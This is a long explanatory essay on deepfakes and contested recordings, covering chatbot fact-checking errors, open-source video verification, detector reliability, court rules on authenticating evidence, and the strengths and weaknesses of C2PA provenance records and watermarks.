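Platforms have broader influence because they decide what appears next to a video. In a study described by FiftyPlusOne, voters distrusted even real videos that carried an AI disclaimer. This finding is some of the best evidence for the argument that authority is shifting to companies, since a platform that wrongly labels real footage as AI can probably make many people doubt it. However, a disclaimer doesn't have to reflect the company's own judgment. On X, for example, users write the corrections that appear as community notes.

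### Chatbots as judges

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a recording is real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined this practice on X, where users can tag the chatbot Grok under any post. The researchers collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025. With help from an AI classifier, they identified nearly 130,000 about the conflict, almost half of which concerned misinformation and verification.

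One case study covers an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that had over 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a community note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Including replies that placed the damage at another airport raises the share to 34%. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

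Suppose Grok would have confirmed 80% of genuine airport videos, a figure I have invented for the sake of the example.

A reply of "real" would then be only about 2.4 times as likely for a real video as for this fake. A user who was 50% sure the video was real before asking should be about 70% sure afterward, but the reply sounds definitive.

After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, although a few replies still called the footage real. Much of Grok's improvement therefore came from the users who wrote the note. DFRLab did not grade all 130,000 posts, so 34% is Grok's error rate for one video, not its general error rate.

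Full Fact began a broader test in February 2026. Its reporters put a neutrally worded question about a claim to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again after publication. In five months they found 39 major errors. Several chatbots treated an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real, and Grok and one Gemini model did the same with the fake picture of the Minab funeral.

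Of the 39 errors, 33 came before Full Fact published its article and six came afterwards. Some chatbots corrected themselves by citing the new article, while others repeated the mistake. Full Fact did not report how many questions it had asked, so the error rate is unknown.

Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models and had reached them through a channel for developers. It said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact contacted it, by which time the chatbot could have found the published fact-checks. OpenAI also said that the test differed from ordinary use of ChatGPT, and that it mattered that Full Fact's questions contained links to posts rather than the files themselves.

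Only one of the 33 earlier errors involved calling real footage AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro made that mistake about a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, and repeated it after the fact-check. Full Fact mostly investigates false claims, so the chatbots had few chances to make this mistake, and the low count is weak evidence that they rarely help people dismiss real recordings.

Chatbots can mistake real pictures for fakes. In June 2025 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told some users the photograph was fake, and that they then accused Newsom of sharing a fake. The forensics specialist Hany Farid, whose team authenticated the photograph, said that people submit pictures that don't fit the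 story they want to tell.

If Farid is right, those users wanted the photograph to be fake and used ChatGPT's answer to support that view, rather than deferring to it. A chatbot can give different people different answers, so each side can post a screenshot that supports its view. The same report cites a survey of dozens of countries in which only about 7% of people used AI to get news, though that was in 2025.

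X also has a conflict of interest, because it profits from attention to fake footage and offers Grok, the tool that people use to check it. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* notes that X pays users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract, and that critics say this encouraged fake war footage.

### Iranians who believed nobody

Doubt does not automatically make people trust the authorities. Alimardani and Rigot write that in June 2025, when Israel was bombing Iran and reliable information was scarce, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing or exaggerating the death toll. They did not accept that the strikes were killing civilians until they saw the results themselves.

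Many residents of Tehran also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which sometimes came in the middle of the night during a communications blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages were circulating too, so anyone who received a warning had to guess whether a bomb was really coming.

Alimardani and Rigot don't estimate how many people reacted this way. They attribute the disbelief mainly to decades of official lies and say AI made it worse. A government with a better record might have kept people's trust. But the example shows that an authority can control the broadcasters and the internet and still not be believed when it reports real deaths.

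### Officials who post fakes

Officials can also lose trust by posting altered images. In January 2026 the account of Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The White House then posted a realistic altered version that showed Levy Armstrong crying. When people objected, a White House official replied that the "memes will continue" (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*).

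Zach Henry, a Republican consultant, said that people who spend all their time online would recognise the picture as a meme, but someone's grandparents might not. People could compare the two versions only because Noem's account had already published the original. If the government had posted only the altered one, Levy Armstrong would have had to contradict it without a picture of her own.

In August, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video that falsely showed an American attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export hub. OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* classified the post as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm from it, though it could still do harm later. Trump had also posted the 2025 video of the boat strike, which was some evidence that the video was real. A sensible viewer should now treat his posting a video as weaker evidence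 that it is real.

Nobody seems to have measured how much trust either post lost. Supporters may have enjoyed the posts, and opponents may have had little trust left to lose. Any loss would be mainly among people who were neither, who might otherwise have believed an official video.

### Who gains if officials don't?

Some authority goes to independent investigators. Journalists and researchers worked out who was responsible for Minab while the Pentagon stayed silent, and Farid's team settled the argument about Newsom's photograph, at least for people willing to consider its findings. But investigators often depend on satellite companies that comply with government requests and on detectors that AI companies control, so they may be unable to check the next strike even if the public trusts them.

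Partisan accounts may also gain authority, because they can respond at once and their followers already trust them. An experiment could test this by giving people reasons to doubt a real video, then showing them conflicting verdicts from a ministry, a newspaper, a chatbot and a favourite commentator. No such experiment seems to exist. Schiff and colleagues measured trust in the media, but they didn't ask who else participants trusted.

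A government can also benefit without being believed. If viewers can't decide whether an officer hit the protester, pressure for an inquiry falls and the officer probably keeps his job. The ministry needs only enough doubt to prevent action, much as slight doubt about Katyn was enough to keep the Allies from acting.

Doubt is much less useful to a government that needs people to act on what it says. It can't evacuate a district if residents think the warning is fake, and it will struggle to win sympathy abroad for children who have died if foreigners dismiss their graves as propaganda.

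## How do investigators and courts test the claim that a recording is fake?

Independent investigators can earn more trust than a ministry because they show how they reached their conclusions, and a patient reader with a laptop can repeat much of the work. Courts settle far fewer disputes over recordings than investigators do, but they can order people to hand over files and answer questions.

Open-source investigation means verifying events from publicly available material, such as posted videos, maps and satellite images. Its best-known manual is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2022. Dashti notes that the protocol isn't binding law but gives investigators and judges a shared vocabulary for collecting, preserving and presenting evidence.

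### A killing in Cameroon

In July 2018, a video spread online showing soldiers leading away two women and two young children and shooting them. Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake news. The investigative team BBC Africa Eye published its findings that September in *Anatomy of a Killing*.

Investigators usually begin by looking for the earliest copy of a video, often by searching the web for individual frames. An old copy can end a dispute at once, as with the 2012 strike footage, more than three years old, that someone passed off as Catalan police violence. The earliest copy has also usually lost the least detail to compression, and whoever posted it may know who filmed it. But an upload date only shows that the video existed by then, and the video may be older.

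The next step is to find where the video was filmed. The team tried to match the distinctive mountain ridge behind the soldiers to the terrain of northern Cameroon. It found a match only after a Cameroonian source suggested looking near the town of Zelevet. Readers didn't have to trust the source, because anyone can compare the ridge in the video with the one on a map.

Satellite images then narrowed the video's date to between late 2014 and February 2016, because one building in it had not been built before that period and another had disappeared afterwards.

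Shadows narrowed down the time of filming much further. A person's height divided by the length of their shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so if someone 1.8 metres tall casts a 1.3-metre shadow, the sun is at about 54 degrees. Once landmarks have given the compass directions, the shadow also shows the sun's direction. Together, the two measurements give the time of day and two possible dates, because the sun follows nearly the same path on two dates each year.

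The BBC concluded that the killings took place between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The shadows fitted September about as well, but the video also shows a footpath that appears on satellite images only in the dry season, from January to April. Weather records can also help date a video, though they usually help less. A wet street counts against a date on which nearby weather stations recorded no rain.

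The government had also based its denial on a claim that people could check, that the army didn't use such guns in that area. The BBC identified one of the guns in the video as a Zastava M21, a Serbian rifle that is uncommon in the region but that some Cameroonian units carry. By the time the BBC published, the government had already announced the arrest of seven soldiers. That announcement came in August, after Amnesty International had also analysed the video. In 2020 a military court sentenced four of the soldiers to ten years in prison.

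### Which checks don't depend on the uploader?

Investigators can check a video by matching landmarks, measuring shadows and comparing satellite images, even if the person who posted it is dishonest. They can also compare it with footage that somebody else filmed from a second angle, lining up the two clips by a sound or a passing car and seeing whether everything else agrees.

The date and location stored inside a file are much weaker evidence. Anyone can edit them, and messaging apps often strip them out.

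Investigators also need to show that they didn't alter the video themselves. They save the file and compute a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone can later confirm that the file is the one the investigators saved. A deepfake can be hashed too, so, as Dashti points out, a matching hash doesn't show that the file was authentic when someone first uploaded it.

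Even a genuine recording may not settle what happened. After the explosion at Gaza City's al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and disagreed about what caused the explosion, but not about whether the footage was real. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of interviews by Columbia Journalism Review, recounts that the Associated Press amended its investigation when new videos came out, though it stood by its broader assessment. CNN added an editor's note, and The New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage.

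### Edited details and missing footage

These methods mostly check the setting, which a forger may have taken from real footage. Henk van Ess, a verification specialist, describes "hybrid AI" images, such as a real photograph of a soldier in which only the uniform badge is fake.

This is a bigger problem for some events than for others. To fake the Cameroon video today, a forger would need a real picture of that hillside from the right few weeks of 2015, which would be hard to find. Faking a blow at yesterday's protest would be easier, because the forger could start from any of many genuine clips. An investigator would then have to focus on what the forger had to invent, such as the moment the baton lands, and look for footage from another camera that was pointing the same way.

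Often no such camera exists. Alison Killing, who works on visual investigations at the Financial Times, says that far less open-source footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria and Ukraine. Investigators have also lost access to some satellite images. Abu-Fadel adds that Google briefly let users generate images in Google Earth, a feature that could have produced fake satellite views, but withdrew it after criticism.

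Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian says investigators once needed little more than a laptop and a phone, but may now need expensive software. A protest in a small town is therefore less likely to get the attention that the BBC gave Zelevet.

### What does a detector's score mean?

An AI detector seems like an easy substitute for this work. It is usually a neural network trained on many labelled examples to tell real files from generated ones. It gives each file a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a file counts as fake.

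A detector's score of 90% doesn't normally mean the clip has a 90% chance of being fake. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of real clips. If 50 out of 1,000 clips are fake, it will flag 45 fakes and 95 real clips, so about two-thirds of the clips it flags will be real.

Detectors rely partly on traces too faint for people to see, such as patterns in the noise between neighbouring pixels. Compression removes fine detail and adds new patterns, so a fake can lose the traces that would have exposed it, and a real clip can gain marks that look suspicious. Detectors also make errors on fakes from new generators, because they were trained on older fakes with different flaws.

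Both problems show up in tests on files from outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected images, audio and video that had circulated in 2024 on 88 websites in 52 languages. Open-source detectors' AUC, a measure of how reliably they score fakes above real files, was 50% lower for video than on older test collections, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Some of the files had been submitted to a checking service, so the collection may contain more hard cases than an ordinary feed. But disputed recordings are hard cases too, and Liang and colleagues' later test on crisis footage was just as discouraging.

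Footage of war crimes is especially hard for detectors to assess because it is often blurred and noisy, and the speech is often not in English. Phones also use AI to sharpen ordinary pictures, which adds to the confusion. Dashti wants judges to ask which exact file the detector examined, which version and threshold the operator used, how often it errs on comparable footage, and whether someone else can reproduce the result. Few of the screenshots that people post online could meet that standard.

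Detectors may not catch up with AI images either. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told American rule-makers in October 2026 that she doesn't believe there will be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Her work includes the labelling of AI content, so she knows the subject well but may favour labels over detection.

### Who has to prove that a video is real?

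In American federal courts, whoever offers a recording as evidence must authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what that party says it is. National Law Review lists ways to meet it, including testimony from a witness with knowledge and comparison with an item the court already accepts as authentic.

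If the protester testified that she was there and that the video shows what happened, a judge would normally let the jury see it. The ministry's lawyer could still argue that the video was fake, and the jury would decide.

This arrangement assumes that judges and jurors can tell genuine recordings from fake ones. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly worse than chance. They also did worse than chance on video, where they were too ready to dismiss genuine clips. Legal training made no difference.

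That last finding about video conflicts with the earlier detection experiments, where participants didn't lean towards calling clips AI. With 28 items spread over four kinds of media, there can't have been many videos, and a few unusual ones could explain the result. Even so, a judge has no good reason to think she can tell whether a recording is fake by watching it closely.

Under guidance summarised in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), Canadian judges should not rely on their own eyes, should use detectors only as an aid, and should ask who is vouching for the recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" has shown that he has the file, but not that it is authentic.

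### Elon Musk under oath

Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. His family sued, and their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recordings of him praising Autopilot's safety. Tesla replied that Musk was the subject of many deepfakes and, according to Fortune (2023), refused to rule out that some of the clips were altered.

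Judge Evette Pennypacker called this position "deeply troubling". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), she objected that it would let famous people say whatever they liked and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". She ordered Musk to testify under oath for up to three hours, including on which statements were really his. Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, just before the trial.

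The order was a sensible response that took little effort, because a speaker is usually the best witness to his own words and can face a perjury charge if he lies about them. This approach works less well when the recording shows someone other than the person under oath. For example, a police chief can truthfully swear that he doesn't know whether an officer hit a protester.

A criminal defendant can't be made to testify about whether a recording is real, because he has the right to stay silent. Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He didn't testify, but his lawyer suggested to the jury that some of the evidence might be deepfaked. Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about what he had done, testified, as did a man who had travelled to Washington with him. The jury convicted Reffitt on all five counts in March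 2022.

Michigan Public (2023) reported in May of that year that courts so far weren't accepting claims that recordings were fake. An Ontario court has since rejected another such claim in *R. v. Medow* (2025), where the defence argued without support that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. These cases are encouraging, but a lawyer with a strong case doesn't need to claim that a recording is fake, so the argument may fail partly because defendants with weak cases are the ones who make it.

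Courts can also punish people who claim in bad faith that a recording is fake. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a verdict after the defence lawyer told jurors, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". People who submit fake recordings can be punished too. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California court ended the case as a sanction after finding that videos appeared to be AI-generated.

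Fakes can deceive investigators, however. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to get someone indicted. Nobody has established that AI made it. The government later dropped the charges, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

### Why the American rules have stalled

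The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has been working on two drafts about AI. Draft Rule 901(c) covers alleged deepfakes. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees AI produced and that no expert testifies about, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match.

Under Rule 901(c), a lawyer couldn't start an inquiry merely by calling a video fake. She would need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI had fabricated at least part of it. If she had such evidence, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the video was more likely than not authentic.

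The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. Brinsa observes that at most two of Capra's eight examples concern what people can see or hear in the recording. Open-source investigators would recognise most of the others.

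The second step could be hard on the protester. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily be enough, because such a witness can honestly mistake a fake for the real thing. That concern is reasonable for someone who merely found a clip, but less so for the person who was hit. She would be wise to keep the phone that recorded the incident.

Both drafts are on hold. In May 2026 the committee decided not to release either for public comment, and on 15 October it heard from a panel of deepfake specialists. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the October event was meant to examine whether the rules were needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

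Rule 707 has also drawn objections that have little to do with deepfakes. In a letter included in the agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the Justice Department argues that the rule could force parties to prove the reliability of hospital monitors and other instruments that courts already accept.

The main argument for waiting is that judges rarely see the problem. In a January 2026 Federal Judicial Center survey, 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned, and it didn't cover state courts, where the problem may be worse in family cases. Judges can already stop lawyers from making baseless claims to a jury, so the delay probably helps people who submit convincing fakes more than it helps people who deny real footage.

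Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a committee there had drafted civil rules on AI evidence and deepfakes and expected to release them in November.

### Dashti's plan for the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, and much of its evidence comes from places its investigators can't safely visit. In 2017 it relied partly on social media videos of executions to issue an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander who died before he could stand trial. Dashti notes that the court has never decided a fully developed claim that evidence was AI-made, and proposes a procedure for deciding such claims.

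Whoever offers a video would start by explaining where it came from and how they collected and preserved it. A recording of a commander ordering a massacre would need a fuller account than a picture used only for background. The lack of a signed provenance record would not normally count for or against a video, since most people who film a war use ordinary phones.

Anyone who wanted extra scrutiny would then have to give a reason to suspect that particular video. Al-Werfalli's lawyers, for example, could have pointed to two versions that didn't match or to an unexplained edit.

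If the reason was good enough, the judges would choose a response proportionate to the doubt and the video's importance. They might ask for the original file or the collection notes, or bring in an expert. They could give the video less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

Requiring an accused person to explain why he calls a video fake seems to conflict with the presumption of innocence. The court's founding treaty puts the burden of proof on the prosecution and forbids imposing "any onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti answers that the accused would only have to give a reason, not prove anything. If he failed to give one, the judges could still decide that the video deserved little weight, and the prosecution would still have to prove its case. The court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi, which doesn't make them prove their innocence either.

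This is mostly convincing, but the comparison with an alibi is imperfect because a man who knows where he was may have no idea how somebody made a fake of him. An innocent commander who hears a flawless imitation of his own voice ordering a massacre would know it was fake but couldn't point to any flaw. The proposal helps him by lowering the threshold when the prosecution holds the original file, and by having the judges consider disclosure before they reject his objection. If the file also looks clean, he may get no further review, so an excellent fake could receive less scrutiny than a clumsy one. He could swear that he never said it, but he would have to give up his right to remain silent.

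A lawyer can suggest in one sentence that a recording might be AI, but answering that claim may require platform records, laboratory work and expert testimony. If a full examination cost a hypothetical $5,000, checking 300 videos would cost $1.5 million. Requiring lawyers to give a specific reason for doubting a recording would spare the prosecution most of that expense.

But a defence team with no money can't pay an expert to find the reason. Dashti would therefore accept a credible, documented alert from a detector as a preliminary ground, and leave full testing of the detector for later. A cynical lawyer could exploit this lenient standard. If he ran those 300 genuine videos through a detector that wrongly flags 10% of real clips, he would have alerts for about 30 of them. The judges would have to insist on some evidence that the detector works on similar footage, or lawyers could still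 easily challenge genuine videos by citing false alerts.

### What can public debate borrow from courts?

A newspaper can't order a ministry to open its server, but it can refuse to treat an unsupported denial as a real dispute. If a minister says a video might be AI, the newspaper can report that he gave no reason and keep his doubt out of the headline. People who post footage should also support their claims, at least by saying how they got it.

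Reporters can also ask the speaker whether the words are his, as Pennypacker did. The speaker can refuse to answer, and they can print that he refused.

Courts sometimes let a jury assume that a party who destroyed evidence did so because it was damaging. Readers can reason similarly about a minister who calls a protester's clip fake while withholding police footage of the same street. They should be cautious, since privacy or a pending trial may be an honest reason to withhold the footage.

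It is much harder to hold officials accountable for false denials made outside court. But if an official accuses a named person of forging a video, in many countries that person can sue him for defamation and bring a court's powers into the dispute. He takes much less risk if he says only that the video may be AI-generated, which is another reason to press him for details.

The public shouldn't borrow the standard of proof from criminal trials. Someone who is 56% sure that an officer hit a protester should not want the officer convicted on that basis, but 56% is easily enough to justify an inquiry.

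## What can signed provenance records and watermarks prove?

Investigators usually have to work out where a recording came from after somebody has disputed it. Camera makers and AI companies can make this easier by having their products mark each file when it is created. The mark can be a signed record of the file's history, attached to the file, or a watermark hidden in the picture or sound.

The main open standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. Version 2.4 of its specification came out in April 2026. The public name for the records is Content Credentials.

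### Inside a signed record

A record is technically called a manifest. In an example from C2PA (2026), a camera takes a photograph and writes several assertions, or statements about the file, such as the camera's details and location. At least one assertion must record how the file began, for instance whether a camera captured it, an AI model generated it or someone opened an existing file for editing.

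Another assertion contains a hash of the photograph, like those investigators compute when they save a file, so the manifest fits only this picture.

The camera lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that it stores. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. If a forger attaches the manifest to a different picture, the hash won't match, and if he corrects the hash, the signature will no longer be valid.

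A signature by itself shows only that the signer had a particular private key. A certificate links that key to an owner, such as a particular company's camera. The validator, the software that checks the file, trusts the certificate if its issuer is on C2PA's trust list. Without such a list, a forger could issue their own certificate in Nikon's name.

Certificates expire, so a validator also needs a record of when the camera signed. An outside service can supply a timestamp, which is a statement of the time signed by that service. C2PA (2025) describes a separate trust list for these services. With a trusted timestamp, people should be able to check a signature long after the certificate has expired.

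### From a phone to a viewer

Suppose the protester's friend films the blow on a phone that signs its videos. The manifest records that a camera captured the video, and may include the time and place. It doesn't have to name the friend, because the core standard covers the history of files rather than the identity of people.

She then blurs the faces of some bystanders in an editing app that supports Content Credentials. Blurring changes the picture, so the phone's hash no longer matches the video. The app checks the phone's manifest, then adds a new one with a new hash, a description of the edit and its own signature. The new manifest lists the original video as an ingredient and includes the result of the app's check.

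C2PA explains that viewers can see this result but can't fully repeat the check, because the edited file usually doesn't contain the original. A viewer who wonders whether the friend changed anything else must trust the app or ask for the unblurred video.

The friend uploads the edited video to a social network, which compresses it and so changes the hash again. The network could add its own manifest describing the compression. If it does, and keeps the earlier manifests, a viewer's software can check the latest hash, signature, certificate and timestamp, then show her the video's history.

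### What does a valid signature show?

A valid signature shows that a holder of the signing key signed the content and that the signed parts have not changed since. Viewers have to judge everything else by how much they trust the signer and the device.

The officer in the video could be an actor. The caption could give the wrong city, though the record might help expose that. The phone could also have filmed a screen playing an AI video, and the record would correctly show that a camera captured the footage. The coalition accepts that provenance alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

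A signature still makes an AI dismissal harder to defend. A minister can dismiss an unsigned video just by saying "it's AI", but to dismiss a signed one he has to suppose that the phone filmed a screen, or that someone tricked it into signing a fake or stole its key. Investigators can examine the phone for signs of these. Each method also takes a forger more effort than prompting a video generator, so a signed video should get a higher likelihood ratio than an unsigned one.

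In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) go further and call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real file is fake. They spend much of the report explaining how to defeat the C2PA standard, though they might be expected to favour it because they work for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA.

Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence, because its owner may be able to interfere with it. Ordinary computers are worse, since the owner can usually replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones are easier to secure because they can isolate the signing program from other apps and from the owner. Since version 2.3, certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is, but when the paper was written there was still no guidance on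 how to show this to viewers.

### The Nikon that signed someone else's picture

A fault at Nikon in 2025 shows how a valid signature can support a false statement. On 27 August, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, and by 4 September it had confirmed the fault, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains how a user named Adam Horshack found it. He put a picture from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6 III's memory card. Then he used the multiple-exposure function, which blends several pictures into one, to combine it with a black frame. The Nikon signed the result as if it were its own photograph. Horshack didn't have to break any cryptography, and he showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI image too.

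Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. Validators reject a revoked certificate only if they check for revocation, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that the available tools didn't do this by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his fraudulently signed pictures correctly failed validation.

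The problem lasted for months. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an Adobe validator still showed the signature on one of these images as valid, while another validator showed it as invalid. Neither validator showed the revocation.

### Other weaknesses in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US National Security Agency, found more general problems with the way the standard uses cryptography. They don't fault the cryptography itself.

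The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without a validator noticing. The easiest replacement would be a later timestamp, since timestamp services normally stamp the current time. Like an internet shutdown that delays her post, this could hurt the protester by making it seem that there was more time for forgery. Her best defence would be to keep a copy with the original timestamp.

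The standard also lets a device exclude parts of a file from the hash, partly so that people can remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the GPS location. The researchers changed the location in one of its photographs, and a validator displayed the false location without warning. An investigator should therefore still match the landmarks in a video to a map, even if the signature is valid.

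Some provenance records stop validating even though nobody has altered the file. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, partly because of expired certificates. An old but genuine recording could therefore fail a check when a court or historian needs it. The specification, however, says the record in its camera example would remain valid indefinitely.

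C2PA launched a conformance programme in 2025 to certify products. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, published by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, says the programme makes products behave consistently. But two conforming validators gave contradictory verdicts on the Nikon picture, which is good evidence that the programme hasn't yet succeeded. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't involve examining the code.

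The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification include some of the changes the researchers suggested, but the researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. That advice is sensible, since a valid record isn't proof. The record is still useful, because most forgers won't have a stolen key or a faulty camera, and an investigator can combine it with witnesses and footage from other cameras.

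### Do platforms keep and show the records?

Google's Pixel 10 phones and some cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon can now sign pictures. C2PA says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, and version 2.3 of its standard extended the credentials to live video. In July 2026, TikTok joined Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI on the coalition's steering committee. None of this shows what share of videos still have a working provenance record when people watch them.

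The best evidence about how platforms label AI content comes from tests with AI-generated files. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that only one of the eight apps told users the video wasn't real. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third.

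Indicator ran another audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67% of the AI content. YouTube labelled roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled just 15 of 105 images, although it belongs to Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has raised concerns about reports that Meta applies the standard inconsistently, even to content from its own AI tools.

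Part of the trouble is that companies mark files in different ways. IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, says Meta's AI tool wrote its label in ordinary metadata that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't read. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's.

Even a platform that reads the records may not show them clearly. Young and colleagues show how several platforms displayed a picture made with a Microsoft AI tool, which had attached Content Credentials to it. LinkedIn displayed an icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting opted in, which someone trying to deceive people wouldn't do.

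These audits tested whether platforms label fakes. They didn't test whether platforms preserve the provenance record of a real video, which someone falsely accused of posting a fake would need. A platform that loses the record of an AI image could easily lose one made by a phone too, since both are C2PA manifests attached to a file.

### What does a missing record show?

A signed provenance record is easy to remove. A screenshot does not preserve it, and neither does a platform that discards metadata from uploaded files. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe", and it warns against assuming anything from their absence.

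How much a missing record should count against a video depends on how common the records are. Suppose 2% of real videos and practically no fakes reach viewers with a valid record. A viewer who was 50% sure that a video was real should still be about 49% sure after finding no record, because nearly all videos lack one, real or fake. But if 90% of real videos kept their records, her confidence should fall to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but the present situation is surely much closer to the first case.

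The reason a record is missing would also matter. If a platform strips the records from every file, a missing record there is no evidence of whether a video is real, no matter how many phones sign their videos.

C2PA lets a lost record be recovered if the creator has stored a copy online. The creator can put a watermark in the video that points to the copy, or software can search for it with a fingerprint, a rough summary of the picture that stays much the same after small changes. A platform's compression changes the video's exact hash, which limits how well this works.

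Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from checking manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all 20 the file exactly matched a signed record that was either still attached or found through a watermark. If the file's hash doesn't match the one in the record, software alone can't tell whether somebody compressed the video or changed what it shows, such as the moment a baton lands. An investigator could still use the recovered record as a lead and ask its signer for the original.

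Recovering a record can also put the person who filmed a video at risk. C2PA warns in *Due Diligence Actions* that a watermark may lead to an earlier manifest containing information that somebody later removed. Someone who deleted her location before posting a video may not want the police to find it. C2PA therefore recommends making this feature optional.

### Why finding no watermark proves little

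An invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID, which OpenAI now uses too, is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture or sound. Unlike a manifest, it can survive a screenshot or ordinary compression.

A video posted in September 2026 seemed to show a police officer freeing a bear cub from a motorway barrier. For *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), Lead Stories put a still from the video into OpenAI's verification tool, which found a SynthID watermark and so identified the video as OpenAI's. According to Google's help page, its Gemini chatbot recognises only content from Google's own AI tools. Someone who checked the video only with Gemini could therefore have got a negative answer, even though the video was fake and had a SynthID watermark.

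A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or edited a file. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that a camera made it, because some generators don't add watermarks, the public can't always use the detectors, and people can remove watermarks. Young and colleagues cite research in which watermark removal was nearly perfect and did little damage to the picture or sound. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors at thirteen AI companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one of them.

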